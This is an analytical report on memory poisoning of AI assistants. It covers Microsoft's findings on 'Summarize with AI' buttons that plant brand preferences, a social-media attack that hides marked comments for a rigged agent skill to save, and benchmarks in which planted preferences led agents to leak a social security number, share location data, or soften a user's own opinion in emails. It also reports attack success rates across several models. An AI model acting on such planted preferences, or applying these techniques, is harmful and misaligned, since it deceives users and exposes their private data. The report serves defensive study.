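Even the most effective control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. The percentages don't measure how common these recommendations were, because an early version of Mozilla's software had selected pairs that were likely to be similar, so only the comparison between groups is reliable. Mozilla estimated that about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group were bad recommendations.

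YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, a spokesperson said that they apply to a particular video or channel and don't block a whole topic. This is a fair objection to the table, because a viewer who rejects one horror clip hasn't clearly refused them all. But it doesn't explain why YouTube still recommended rejected channels. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" cut this substantially, to about 0.1%, but a user who refuses a named channel expects none. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel themselves, perhaps through a search, though Mozilla doubts that this accounts for every case.

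A second study found that "Not interested", one of the weakest buttons in Mozilla's experiment, could work very well. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used programs that behaved like YouTube users. Each program watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, then repeated a single action to try to get rid of the resulting recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of those recommendations from the home page on average. None of the actions had much effect on the suggestions beside a video that was playing.

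The gap between 11% and 88% probably comes from how the two studies used the button. Liu and colleagues' programs clicked it repeatedly on the same topic and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers clicked it when they wanted to, on any subject, and kept watching videos in between. Mozilla also counted the suggestions beside videos, where both studies found the controls less effective. If this explanation is right, YouTube treated each refusal as one more piece of evidence, so many refusals could add up, but later viewing could outweigh them.

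Mozilla noticed that the two more effective controls in its results sound like instructions ("don't recommend this channel", "remove this from my history"), while the two weaker ones sound like opinions. Mozilla did not know how YouTube handled any of them internally, so the pattern may be a coincidence. But a system that treats an instruction as an opinion will follow it only some of the time, and an assistant that stores a user's refusal as a sentence may do the same.

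People also have to find a control before they can use it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults, and 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Mozilla's volunteers sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos when they could see the extra button and 37 when they couldn't. Volunteers varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant, but it was significant without the most active ones (50 against 23).

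Both studies describe YouTube as it was in 2021 and 2022. YouTube has since begun to accept preferences in ordinary language. In November 2025 it started testing a feed that users could shape by typing what they wanted to see, which Social Media Today compared with tools under development at X and Instagram. NDTV Profit's *YouTube Gets A New Look* (2026) quotes YouTube's post of 22 October 2026 announcing the feature for its redesigned home page. Engadget's *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?* (2026) reports that custom feeds are available only in English in the United States and expire after 30 days without use.

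Like a sentence in an assistant's memory, a custom feed relies on a short text about what someone likes. But the user types this text herself, can see and edit it at the top of the feed, and it applies only to that feed. However, YouTube says that videos watched in a custom feed enter the ordinary watch history and may affect the main home page. Custom feeds are also better suited to requesting videos than to refusing them, so they don't solve the problem Mozilla described.

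### What assistants can borrow

The most useful practice to copy is recording confidence separately from preference. An assistant could save "The user prefers Fernley's" with a measure of how well founded it is, and give the preference little influence until the user confirms it. That measure should depend mainly on where the preference came from, not on how often it appears. Counting has the same weakness as the rule that a preference must appear in two conversations. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, a diet mentioned once would get a confidence of 41, and a claim planted in twenty places would get 801. Counting works for television because each viewing is weak evidence and there are many of them, but a direct statement from the user is strong evidence the first time.

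That requires a reliable record of origin, and the defence against forged requests is a good model. A token lets ordinary code check where a request came from, without asking a language model to judge its content. In an assistant, code could label each piece of text with its source when it arrives and keep the label when the text is saved to memory. Zhan and colleagues' results with correct labels suggest that this would help considerably. Neither check can establish what the user intended, because a genuine request from her own browser may be one she didn't mean to make, and an article she pastes into a chat may not express her own preferences.

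Expiry and limited scope also transfer well to assistant memory, at least for tastes. If "prefers Fernley's" applied only to grocery shopping and expired after a month without use, a planted preference would do less damage and a real one would be easy to restore.

Weighting becomes less useful when an assistant acts. A recommender mostly ranks items, so a doubtful signal can move a shop from fifth place to fourth and leave the choice to the user. An agent that orders groceries has to pick one shop and pay the full amount, however weak the signal. If its confidence is low, it should ask the user first. Even high confidence is not enough, because twenty past orders make it likely that our user would choose the same grocer again but don't authorise the agent to place the next order.

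AI assistants have the least reason to copy how recommenders treat refusals. A recommender that weighs "don't recommend this channel" against later clicks will sometimes show the channel again, which is annoying. An assistant could do serious harm if it weighed a refusal to share medical records against a helpful-sounding sentence in its memory, so such a refusal should be stored as a setting, without a confidence score.

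## Steering product, source and tool recommendations

Real companies already attempt what Fernley's does in these examples. They hide a request behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which is a link that opens an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok. The request asks the assistant to remember the company, usually as a trusted source. Microsoft named this practice *AI Recommendation Poisoning* in February 2026.

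### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipes. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. One prompt promoted a site whose address was easy to confuse with a better-known site's address. The most aggressive prompts were written to insert whole paragraphs of advertising into memory, including product features and selling points.

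These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the sentence, or what anyone later bought or believed. Its post describes a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after a poisoned recommendation, but the story is an illustration and the provider is made up. The AI-generated summary in an OECD incident database entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), misreported the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

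The number of companies using such buttons could be much higher than 31, since a search of email traffic misses any button whose link nobody emailed. Microsoft says the buttons' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, but it gives no success rates. The laboratory rates for planted sentences are not a substitute, because they were measured with hostile documents, while a pre-filled prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it.

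Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, including CiteMET ("Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable"), a software package that generates the links. An earlier version of Microsoft's post also named AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates them. Both derive from a method that the marketer Metehan Yesilyurt published in June 2025. *ShareButtons released* announces a similar free generator.

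The promoters offer little evidence that the method changes what assistants recommend. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) presents screenshots of website traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. That traffic could come from people following a link in the summary they had just asked for, rather than from anything stored in memory. In *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, written for the company that maintains the package, Berry (2025) invites readers to ask ChatGPT which articles they have recently looked at. A correct answer would show that ChatGPT can recall a page, but not that it favours the publisher.

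Yesilyurt expects few visitors to click and compares the method to building a re-marketing list. He suggests a shop could promote the buttons before Black Friday, so that its brand is already in their AI assistants' memory when customers start asking what to buy.

### Sources, products and tools

Microsoft gives six of the shorter prompts as examples. Five instruct the assistant to remember a company as a source of information, and the sixth promotes a service, an event-planning platform.

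A product preference mainly affects questions about what to buy. If our user's assistant has stored "The user prefers Fernley's", it names the shop when she asks where to order lentils, and she can compare its prices with another grocer's. A source preference can also affect factual questions. If the assistant has stored "The user trusts Fernley's food blog", it may rely on the blog when she asks whether tinned lentils are less nutritious than dried ones. She may then get a grocer's view of which lentils are worth buying, even though she didn't ask for a shopping recommendation.

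Even if the answer cites the blog, the user can't see which other sources the assistant passed over. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the day's top news from an assistant that has stored one outlet as the most reliable. She believes she is getting a balanced overview but gets one publication's choice of stories.

Trust in a source can also help other attackers. Many of the sites Microsoft found have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that treats a whole site as authoritative may give extra weight to a stranger's comment there.

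A tool preference affects what an agent does, often before its user sees anything. In the Role Grounding experiments, agents that had stored a false preference for a tool often gave that tool private data. Our user can ignore a poor suggestion for a grocer, but she can't take back an email address once her agent has shared it.

### Why a stored liking is hard to notice

An advertisement normally names the seller, and the reader can tell that somebody paid for it. A planted preference instead takes effect weeks later, when the assistant answers a question the user asked. If the assistant explains its suggestion, it may cite the planted preference as the user's own taste.

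People are also poor judges of how much an assistant has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries, found that the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. The participants did not consider themselves especially trusting of AI, so general scepticism may not protect people much. The study did not involve memory, but users who underestimate the influence of a summary they have read are unlikely to be better at judging the influence of a sentence hidden in the assistant's memory.

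An attentive user would also struggle to say what an unbiased answer looks like. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models almost always chose certain brands when the products were otherwise identical. This preference disappeared when the products differed in quality, and product details then explained 82% of the variation in recommendations. So favoring one brand doesn't prove tampering. If planted preferences work like these built-in ones, they will matter most between similar products, where the user has the least reason to object. Asking again may not help her, because recommendations also vary from one query to the next, according to a SparkToro report cited in Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: "Summarize With AI" Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*.

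A stored preference can influence the answer to an unrelated question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about buying something for a moody cat, and whose assistant remembers that she enjoys a lively home full of people. Words such as "lively" and "reunion" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the memory, but were much more likely with it.

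Microsoft explains in its post where Copilot users can find and delete saved memories, though users have to suspect something before they go looking. It therefore overstates the problem when it calls the manipulation "invisible" and says users wouldn't know how to check for it or fix it.

### Opinions planted through social media

The buttons contain an explicit request to remember something, which a filter can search for. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) designed an attack that uses ordinary-looking social media comments that contain no such request.

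The attack assumes that a user has an OpenClaw agent summarise trending posts every day. The agent does this with a *skill*, an add-on that tells it how to carry out a task. The attacker publishes the skill for anyone to install and posts comments that praise, for example, one car brand over its rival. Small wording changes in these comments form a statistical pattern that human readers won't notice but the skill can detect. The skill summarises the whole discussion, as the user expects, but has the agent save only the marked comments, each with a note on the later decisions it is relevant to. Each part looks harmless when checked separately, because the skill contains no opinion and the comments contain no instruction.

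Seo and colleagues tested this on a private copy of a social platform, with 7,000 comments about brands, celebrity rumours, political issues and politicians. The brand comments covered 50 pairs of rival brands. After the agent had saved the comments, the researchers asked it which product to buy or what it thought of a topic. A judge model decided whether each answer took the attacker's side, and the researchers corrected its labels after checking 5,160 of them.

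| Model | Recommended the attacker's brand, clean memory | Recommended the attacker's brand, poisoned memory | Took the attacker's side, all four subjects, clean memory | Took the attacker's side, all four subjects, poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 97% | 19.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47% | 100% | 26.6% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 12% | 100% | 12.9% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% | 100% | 21.6% | 99.3% |
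| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 100% | 10.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14% | 100% | 16.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 98% | 41.8% | 91.0% |

With a clean memory, some models mostly declined to choose between the brands. MiniMax-M2.7 gave a neutral answer 84% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini did so 70% of the time. For these models, the planted comments mainly turned neutral answers into recommendations.

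Opinions were easier to plant than false facts. The researchers also planted support for 200 conspiracy claims about historical events. The model had rejected 94.5% of these claims with a clean memory, but accepted them in 28% of cases once the support was in its memory. The rate rose to 63% when the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones, so that the model could no longer rely on what it knew. A model likewise has no prior knowledge it can use to check a claim about which brand someone likes.

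The saved comments also affected emails that agents wrote for the user. When the user had explicitly taken the opposite view, GPT-5.5 weakened her position in 86.7% to 100% of drafts, depending on the subject. This is more serious than the effect on recommendations, because the agent had her real opinion and a stranger's comment still softened it. GPT-5.5 was affected less often when it summarised emails, with a rate as low as 33.3% for celebrity rumours. The paper's abstract applies its figure of 91% for GPT-5.5 to all four tasks, but that figure covers only recommendations and opinion questions.

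Most of the effect comes from the rigged skill. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers removed both the marking and the notes, so the agent summarised the attacker's comments along with everything else. It then recommended the attacker's brand 22% of the time, slightly less than with a clean memory. With the marking but not the notes, it recommended the brand 83% of the time.

A smaller test with real Reddit discussions had similar results. With an empty memory, 45.0% of the agent's answers leaned towards a chosen side. This rose to 55.0% after the agent had saved a summary of all the comments, and to 73.3% when it had saved only the comments on that side. Flooding a discussion with praise for Fernley's would therefore achieve much less than controlling which comments the agent saves.

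But getting the skill to users may not be difficult. It passed eight security scanners and the checks of ClawHub, OpenClaw's official skill store. A language-model filter flagged only 7 of the 7,000 comments, though it caught every comment with an explicit instruction in a comparison set.

The saved records are memory poisoning but not quite fake preferences, because they present each opinion as something seen in social media comments and attribute only an interest in the topic to the user. They still steered the assistant's answers. Zhan and colleagues found that correct source labels stopped most unauthorised actions, but labels may be less effective at stopping an assistant from adopting a stranger's preferences. In this attack, the skill also supplied the wording that made the comments seem important, so a neutral label might work better.

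### Marketing or deception?

Yesilyurt calls his method "SEO for AI memory". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a page to rank higher in search results, and most of it is legitimate. Microsoft compares the buttons with adware, which is software that gets onto people's devices and forces advertisements on them.

Berry's own sample button says only "Summarize in ChatGPT", although its prompt also asks ChatGPT to remember his company. He describes the method as "user-initiated shares", and the first argument for calling the buttons marketing is that nothing happens until the visitor presses one. The prompt also appears in the link's address and then in the assistant's input field. But a visitor can't hover over a link to see its address on a phone, where Berry says most AI use takes place. Reflectiz, a security company that found such buttons on live commercial websites, reports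 that the prompt runs immediately, without asking for confirmation, so the assistant may already have saved the sentence by the time the visitor reads it.

Berry also argues that visitors get a useful summary or analysis of the page. They do, but the button could provide that without asking the assistant to remember anything. Many of the buttons Yesilyurt suggests have no such request, including one that finds substitutes for a recipe's ingredients and one that plans a trip. A writer at Search Engine Journal likewise accepted the plain summary button but objected to the unexpected instruction as a bad experience for the user.

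Another defence is that the assistant remains free to refuse. De Wet (2026) reports in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild could swing enterprise cloud* that Berry, the person behind CiteMET, said the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive. Berry also advises against "manipulative prompts", meaning ones that tell an assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, though his reason is that AI platforms detect them. This defence does not address the charge of deception. Even a polite request can deceive, and this one influences the assistant because it appears to come from the user.

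Search optimisation is a better comparison. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, Schneier (2026) also places the technique "along the same lines" and expects it to become big business. But his prediction does not amount to an endorsement, and search optimisation has its own dishonest forms, which search engines have fought for years. Search results are also public, so if a page climbs unfairly, its rivals can notice and the search engine can demote it for everyone. A planted preference is stored in an assistant's private memory of one user, where neither rivals nor other users can see it.

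Yesilyurt's own comparison of SEO and CiteMET supports this objection. In a second article, he writes that SEO gets content "discovered and validated", while CiteMET gets it "remembered and cited", so the user loses the validation. In the same article, he recommends ending each post with a note asking AI systems to cite his site as a primary source. The note doesn't need a button, so the defence that the visitor chose to click doesn't apply.

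Microsoft compares these prompts to adware because they persist on the user's side, arrive without the user's clear awareness or consent, and repeatedly promote the same brand. All three similarities hold when an assistant obeys a hidden prompt. But an assistant may ignore the prompt, and a saved memory is usually easier to delete than unwanted software. Adware is also easier to notice because its advertisements appear on the screen.

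A button that only summarises a page is ordinary marketing, and so is one that openly offers to have the assistant remember the company. A button that promises a summary but also secretly asks the assistant to remember the company is deceptive, even if the assistant refuses. Microsoft is right that users haven't consented to this, but its harm scenarios, such as a business ruined by cryptocurrency advice, go well beyond what it measured.

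### Enforcement and advertising

When Microsoft published its findings, Search Engine Journal wrote that it was unclear whether AI platforms would punish the practice or leave it as a grey-area tactic. Reflectiz later found that some companies had continued the practice, although most of the "Ask AI" links it saw were harmless. Microsoft filters known patterns of prompt injection and separates the user's instructions from outside content, but this separation has an obvious gap when the outside content arrives as the user's own prompt. Microsoft also gives security teams a way to search email and Teams messages for AI links that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted", which a company could avoid by rewording its prompt.

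ChatGPT may use saved memories in its web searches, so a planted liking for a brand could change which products it finds as well as which it recommends. In the consumer Copilot app, paid advertisements may also draw on saved memories, so a planted preference could affect which ones a user sees. Opting out of personalised advertising would leave the planted preference in memory, where Copilot could still use it in its answers.

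## How a stored sentence can override a privacy setting or a default

A planted sentence can contradict a choice our user has made, unlike the planted liking for Fernley's, a shop she has never expressed a view about. Suppose she has refused to share her location. Some weeks later her assistant reads a hostile web page and saves "The user gladly shares her location to get better results." Then she asks where she can buy lentils nearby.

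"Override" can mean several things here. The recorded choice might change, so that a switch she turned off is now on. The switch might stay off while the assistant sends her location anyway. Or the switch might work as designed while the same information reaches the same shop by another route. She could discover the first by looking at her settings, but not the other two, because they leave the settings unchanged.

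If she had never made a choice about location, the stored sentence would only override a default. Real preferences routinely override defaults, which is why assistants store them.

### Where the refusal is kept

Her phone's operating system may hold the refusal as a switch that code enforces. Let r be 1 if the assistant requests her coordinates and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. The phone releases the coordinates only if

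r × s = 1.

The planted sentence can change r from 0 to 1 by making the request seem welcome. It has no effect on s, which the phone stores outside the model, so the product stays at 0. The assistant can still suggest that she turn location on, and may add that she usually likes local results. If she agrees, she has made a new choice partly because of a false reminder.

The refusal may instead be a line of text, such as "Never share my location" in her custom instructions or her assistant's memory. No code checks it, so s drops out of the formula and only the model's decision remains. If both sentences are in the context, the result depends on which one the model gives more weight.

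A remembered refusal also has no effect unless the system retrieves it into the context. When a user asks about nearby shops, a similarity search may rank a planted sentence about getting better results above "Never share my location". Some memory systems also replace an old value when a new one arrives. If such a system mistook the planted sentence for a change of mind, it would delete the real refusal.

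The assistant can change some settings itself. For example, it might have a tool for changing the phone's settings, so that a user can say "turn on location for this trip". Code still enforces the setting, but the model can now change its value. A planted sentence only has to cause the model to choose the wrong value once, because the code then enforces that value. Deleting the sentence from memory doesn't change the setting back.

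Computer scientists call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to define the security of agents, applies the term to indirect prompt injection. The assistant has permission to change the setting because its user may want that, and the web page's author uses that permission through the assistant.

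OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists expanding permissions among the side effects a model should minimize. In one of its examples, a compromised company page includes an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication, and the assistant should ask the user before doing so. This confirmation is more dependable if ordinary code requires it, because a model may not ask about location sharing if its memory already contains a sentence saying that the user likes it.

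### Cookie banners, app permissions and opt-out forms

A browsing agent also makes privacy choices on websites and in apps that have no access to the assistant's settings. While it looks for lentils, it may encounter a cookie banner on one shop's site and a request for her location on the next. Each site records the agent's click as her choice, so the agent now sets a separate s for every site.

The agent may well accept a cookie banner without any planted sentence, because the banner covers the page and accepting is often the quickest way to remove it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents have to fill in details their users left out, while carefully controlling the effects on the outside world. A user who asks the agent to find lentils hasn't said what to do about cookies. Asking her about every banner would be tiresome, and OpenAI warns that constant requests for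 confirmation can get users into the habit of approving everything. The agent therefore has to guess what she wants, and a memory that she gladly shares her location looks like good evidence.

App permissions can weaken even a privacy setting that code enforces. If an agent can operate the phone's screen, it may be able to press "Allow" when an app requests the user's location. The operating system would then treat the permission as the user's own choice. The user's protection depends on whether the phone's code lets an agent answer such requests.

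An agent can harm a user by failing to submit an opt-out form. Suppose she has asked it to opt her out of data sharing wherever a company offers a form. A planted sentence saying that she enjoys personalised offers might lead the agent to skip one. The company would go on using her data under its default, and she would see no new purchase or message to alert her.

These are inferences from how the controls work. Neither Pulipaka and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues measured how often agents accept consent banners or how much a planted sentence would change how often they do.

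### When the switch stays off and the data leaves anyway

If her phone blocks location access, the assistant cannot get her coordinates, but it may still have her postcode from a delivery email or her street from an earlier chat. If its memory contains the planted sentence, it may add the postcode to a web search or type it into a shop's form. The location switch is still off and has worked correctly, because it controls only whether the phone reads her position.

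A stored sentence can override a privacy setting or a default through existing features, since ChatGPT may already use a remembered location in its web searches. The Role Grounding experiments showed that a fake preference can lead an agent to put private data into a request to a tool, but they used a simulated platform and did not include a privacy switch.

OpenAI wants its models to treat any web request that contains sensitive user data as a side effect. In one example from the Model Spec, a user asks about a tax credit and supplies her income and social security number. A web page offers an instant check that would put both numbers into a web address. The assistant should look for a more legitimate source and answer without sending either number.

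Siu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent should check whether the current task permits it to use a remembered piece of information, even if it obtained that information properly. For example, a grocer needs the user's address to deliver an order, but the agent doesn't need to send the address anywhere to find out which shops stock lentils.

An enforced switch could even make this kind of leak more likely. When the phone blocks a request, the model may receive only a message that the location is unavailable, which could look the same whether she refused or the signal failed. The planted sentence would then be the only evidence in the context about her wishes, so a helpful assistant would look for her location elsewhere.

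How serious this is depends on why she turned location off. If she did it to save the battery, she may not mind a search that includes her postcode, but if she did it to keep shops from learning where she lives, the search defeats that purpose.

The four kinds of control also differ in what she has to repair afterwards:

| Where the refusal is kept | What kind of override is possible | What remains after she deletes the planted sentence |
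|---|---|---|
| A switch enforced by code | The data leaves by another route | The data already sent |
| Text that the model reads | The assistant disregards the refusal, or the memory system replaces it | The data already sent, and possibly no refusal |
| A switch the assistant can operate | The recorded choice changes | A switch that is still on |
| A banner, permission or form elsewhere | The agent records a different choice, or never records hers | The choice held by the site or app |

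### The argument for expecting an override

The reasoning behind these cases has three premises:

1. The model reads the stored sentence as the user's own word.
2. A specific statement from the user outranks a general default.
3. Nothing outside the model enforces her refusal.

If all three are true, the assistant has every reason to share her location and nothing stops it.

The premise that no code enforces the user's refusal is the easiest to check, because it depends on how the product works. It holds when the refusal is stored only as text. The phone's own switch does enforce a refusal, provided that the assistant can't operate it, but a postcode in an email may have no such protection. If the assistant can change a setting or click a banner, code enforces the assistant's latest choice, which may differ from the user's.

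### Does the model take the sentence as the user's word?

Dash and colleagues found that agents typically retrieve memory entries without checking where they came from and treat them as trusted knowledge. Zhan and colleagues' results for memories without a source are consistent with this.

Model developers try to prevent this kind of confusion. Under OpenAI's rule, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default. Similarly, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of the values and judgement it wants its Claude models to have, says that Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not as commands.

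Such a rule applies most clearly when the outside text first arrives. When the assistant later retrieves the planted sentence from memory, the sentence may not be marked as coming from a web page. Even if the model applies the rule perfectly, the rule may not help much against a preference, because a sentence like "The user gladly shares her location" isn't a command. The model can treat it purely as information and still conclude that she wouldn't mind sharing her location.

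Anthropic wants Claude to take account of "background desiderata", the standards and preferences that a user might not mention even if asked. This is sensible because it helps an assistant avoid pestering people. But it also means a stored sentence can override a privacy setting or a default even if the model doesn't take the sentence as the user's own word. The model only has to treat it as reasonable evidence of what the user wants.

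The content of a stored sentence isn't enough to determine whether the preference is genuine. For *Position*, one researcher went through all 45 injected tasks in two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and wrote a plausible legitimate version of each. For example, an attacker might have an agent send a user's passport and bank details to an outside address, but a user might also want this for a visa application. Siu and colleagues conclude that security depends on who issued a command and for what task. The exercise doesn't show that the legitimate versions are likely, and some requests are still suspicious enough to justify asking the user. A request to share a location is not that suspicious, because people share their locations every day.

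The evidence therefore supports the premise well for memory systems that lose the source of an entry. The support is weaker for systems that keep the source, because correct labels stopped most of the unauthorised actions in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

### Does a specific statement outrank a default?

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by those from the developer of an app and then those from the user. Guidelines are the lowest level with any authority. The model can set a guideline aside without an explicit instruction, based on "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history", but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default.

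A remembered preference can legitimately override a guideline, such as the one against swearing. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI says personalisation should never override a principle above the guideline level. The duty to limit side effects is a root rule, so no preference, real or planted, should be able to override it.

But this rule depends on what the user wants. OpenAI expects an assistant and its user to share an understanding of a task's scope, including what data the task may use. A false memory that the user has accepted location sharing could lead the assistant to share her location while apparently following the rule. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring the original user or developer to approve any change to an agreed scope, even when a wider one seems to be in the user's interest, and a sentence in memory is not an approval. The requirement helps less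 if the assistant and the user never settled whether the task could use her location.

A remembered sentence's authority depends on how the product inserts it into the context. Under OpenAI's scheme, an instruction normally has the authority of the message that contains it, while text in quotation marks or a data block has none unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If two instructions have equal authority, the one in the later message prevails. A refusal the user types today would therefore override an earlier planted sentence of equal authority, but a planted sentence could override the user's written refusal if the product inserts it later as a plain user message.

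One example in the Model Spec resembles the memory problem. A shop's developer gives the assistant a quoted block of a customer's communication preferences, to use for style only. The block includes instructions to add a particular thank-you line and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should add the line and refuse the discount. Treating all memory this way would protect our user's location, but it would also stop the assistant from using her vegetarian diet to choose recipes, since that goes well beyond style.

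Anthropic describes defaults as what Claude does without other instructions. Users can adjust them within limits set by the operator, the company that built the product, and a planted preference could look like such an adjustment. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, but it accepts that firm rules make sense when mistakes would be serious or when a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". Both reasons apply to a refusal to share personal data.

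Neither company's approach supports the override in the location case. A specific statement can outrank a default, but our user chose to refuse location access, and her choice is just as specific as the planted sentence. The rule applies only if the model mistakes her choice for a default. That could happen if the context contains only "location: off", because the switch looks the same whether she turned it off or never touched it. A product could avoid this mistake by recording who set the switch.

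These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies say the models don't always behave that way. For example, GPT-5.5 weakened a user's stated opinion in Seo and colleagues' email tests.

### How often fabricated preferences displaced safeguards

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested planted preferences against models' default safeguards. It is a benchmark of 644 harmful tasks covering five kinds of attack, including memory poisoning. For the memory poisoning tasks, a language model wrote short preference statements about an imaginary user, and a second model checked that they would pass for ordinary preferences. The statements reached the agent's memory through material such as emails, code comments and product descriptions.

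In a later session, the agent faced a risky situation in which it should normally refuse to act, taken from an existing collection, Agent-SafetyBench. Its memory system retrieved the planted statements by similarity. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully achieved the harmful goal.

In one example, a user asks the agent to post each line of a text file on social media, and one line contains a social security number. The planted preferences suggest that she routinely automates her uploads and keeps private files elsewhere. The agent posts the number with the rest of the file. The false preferences make checking the file seem unnecessary, even though the agent never receives an instruction to ignore a safeguard.

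Jiang and colleagues also tried two defences. One repeated the user's request in every round of the interaction, and the other used a trained detector to look for malicious instructions in the material that tools returned. These are the success rates of the memory attack:

| Model | No added defence | Request repeated | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 48.0% | 32.4% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 34.6% | 24.3% | 30.9% |
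| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.3% | 27.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 43.2% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 8.1% | 32.7% |

The average is about 51% without a defence, 32% with the repeated request and 38% with the detector. Repeating the request worked better than the detector on every model except GPT-4o, possibly because it gives the user's current words more weight relative to the remembered ones. The detector has less to find because a false preference doesn't have to contain an instruction.

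Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in which Jiang and colleagues inserted a harmful task into the output of its tools, but the memory attack succeeded against it 38.8% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were also more vulnerable to the memory attack than to the tool attack, while the other three models were more vulnerable to the tool attack. The comparison is imperfect because the two attacks used different tasks, but it suggests that a model can be good at rejecting hostile instructions and still accept a false account of its user.

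Jiang and colleagues published no success rates for agents with a clean memory. They did check that GPT-5.1 consistently refused the harmful tasks when they used it as a monitor, so the planted preferences probably account for most of its 51.3% success rate. The other models might have carried out some of the tasks without planted preferences, so their rates may overstate the effect of memory. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

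Another part of AgentLAB tests something closer to a refusal written as text. The researchers told a shopping agent to favour cheaper products in its standing instructions. They then added text to search results and product pages to steer it towards other goals, sometimes by pretending that the user had updated her preferences. In one case, the agent bought a T-shirt for $49.99 instead of one for $13.71 that also met the requirements. This kind of attack succeeded 92.2% of the time on Qwen-3 and 73.7% on GPT-5.1, but only 15.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

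An explicit written instruction therefore gave much more protection with some models than with others. We can't assume the same result for our user's location, because the false text was on the pages the agent read, not in its memory. The attack also combined false preferences with other tactics, such as claims about company policy. And a model might follow an instruction not to share personal data more reliably than an instruction to save money.

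AgentLAB provides evidence that a fabricated preference can override a default safeguard, but it does not test whether one can override a choice a user has made in a real product's privacy controls. Pulipaka and colleagues tested live products, but only up to the point where a memory was saved, so their tests don't answer this question either.

To test directly whether a planted sentence overrides a location setting, researchers would switch location off, then give the assistant the same requests with and without the sentence. They would have to check the searches and forms the assistant sends as well as the switch, because the assistant can include a postcode in a search query while the switch still reads "off".

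## Whether a stored preference counts as consent

Suppose our user's assistant finds the planted sentence "The user gladly shares her location to get better results" in its memory, and therefore clicks "Accept" on a grocer's banner and fills in her postcode. The grocer now has her data and a record of a click. Whether she has consented is a legal question that depends partly on what the planted sentence means.

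A stored preference for local results could mean that the user likes results that suit where she lives. It could also be permission for a company to use her location for some purpose, or the withdrawal of an earlier refusal, such as an opt-out from the sale of her data.

A preference, a permission and a withdrawn refusal don't imply one another, even when the preference is real. Suppose a user tells her assistant that she likes shops within walking distance. She may still want to look at a map herself and not tell any shop where she lives. If she later gives one grocer her address for a delivery, she has permitted that use but hasn't withdrawn her refusal to let the grocer sell the address. An assistant that treats her preference as permission, or her permission as a change of mind about data sales, makes a mistake without an attacker's help.

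### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* explains that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count.

The planted sentence isn't consent because it doesn't indicate her wishes. The same sentence would be hard to count as consent even if it were real. It doesn't name a company or a use, so it is hardly specific, and she could not have been informed about a shop that her assistant had not yet found.

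Companies don't always need consent to use personal data. The GDPR allows other grounds, such as carrying out a contract, so a grocer can use an address to deliver a user's order. A false permission matters when the company has only consent to rely on, for example to add the user's location to an advertising profile.

*Article 7 Conditions for consent* requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 6(1)(a) GDPR)* recommends recording the exact wording, the time and the technical sequence of events. The grocer's log could contain all of this and still prove only that someone or something clicked "Accept" in her browser.

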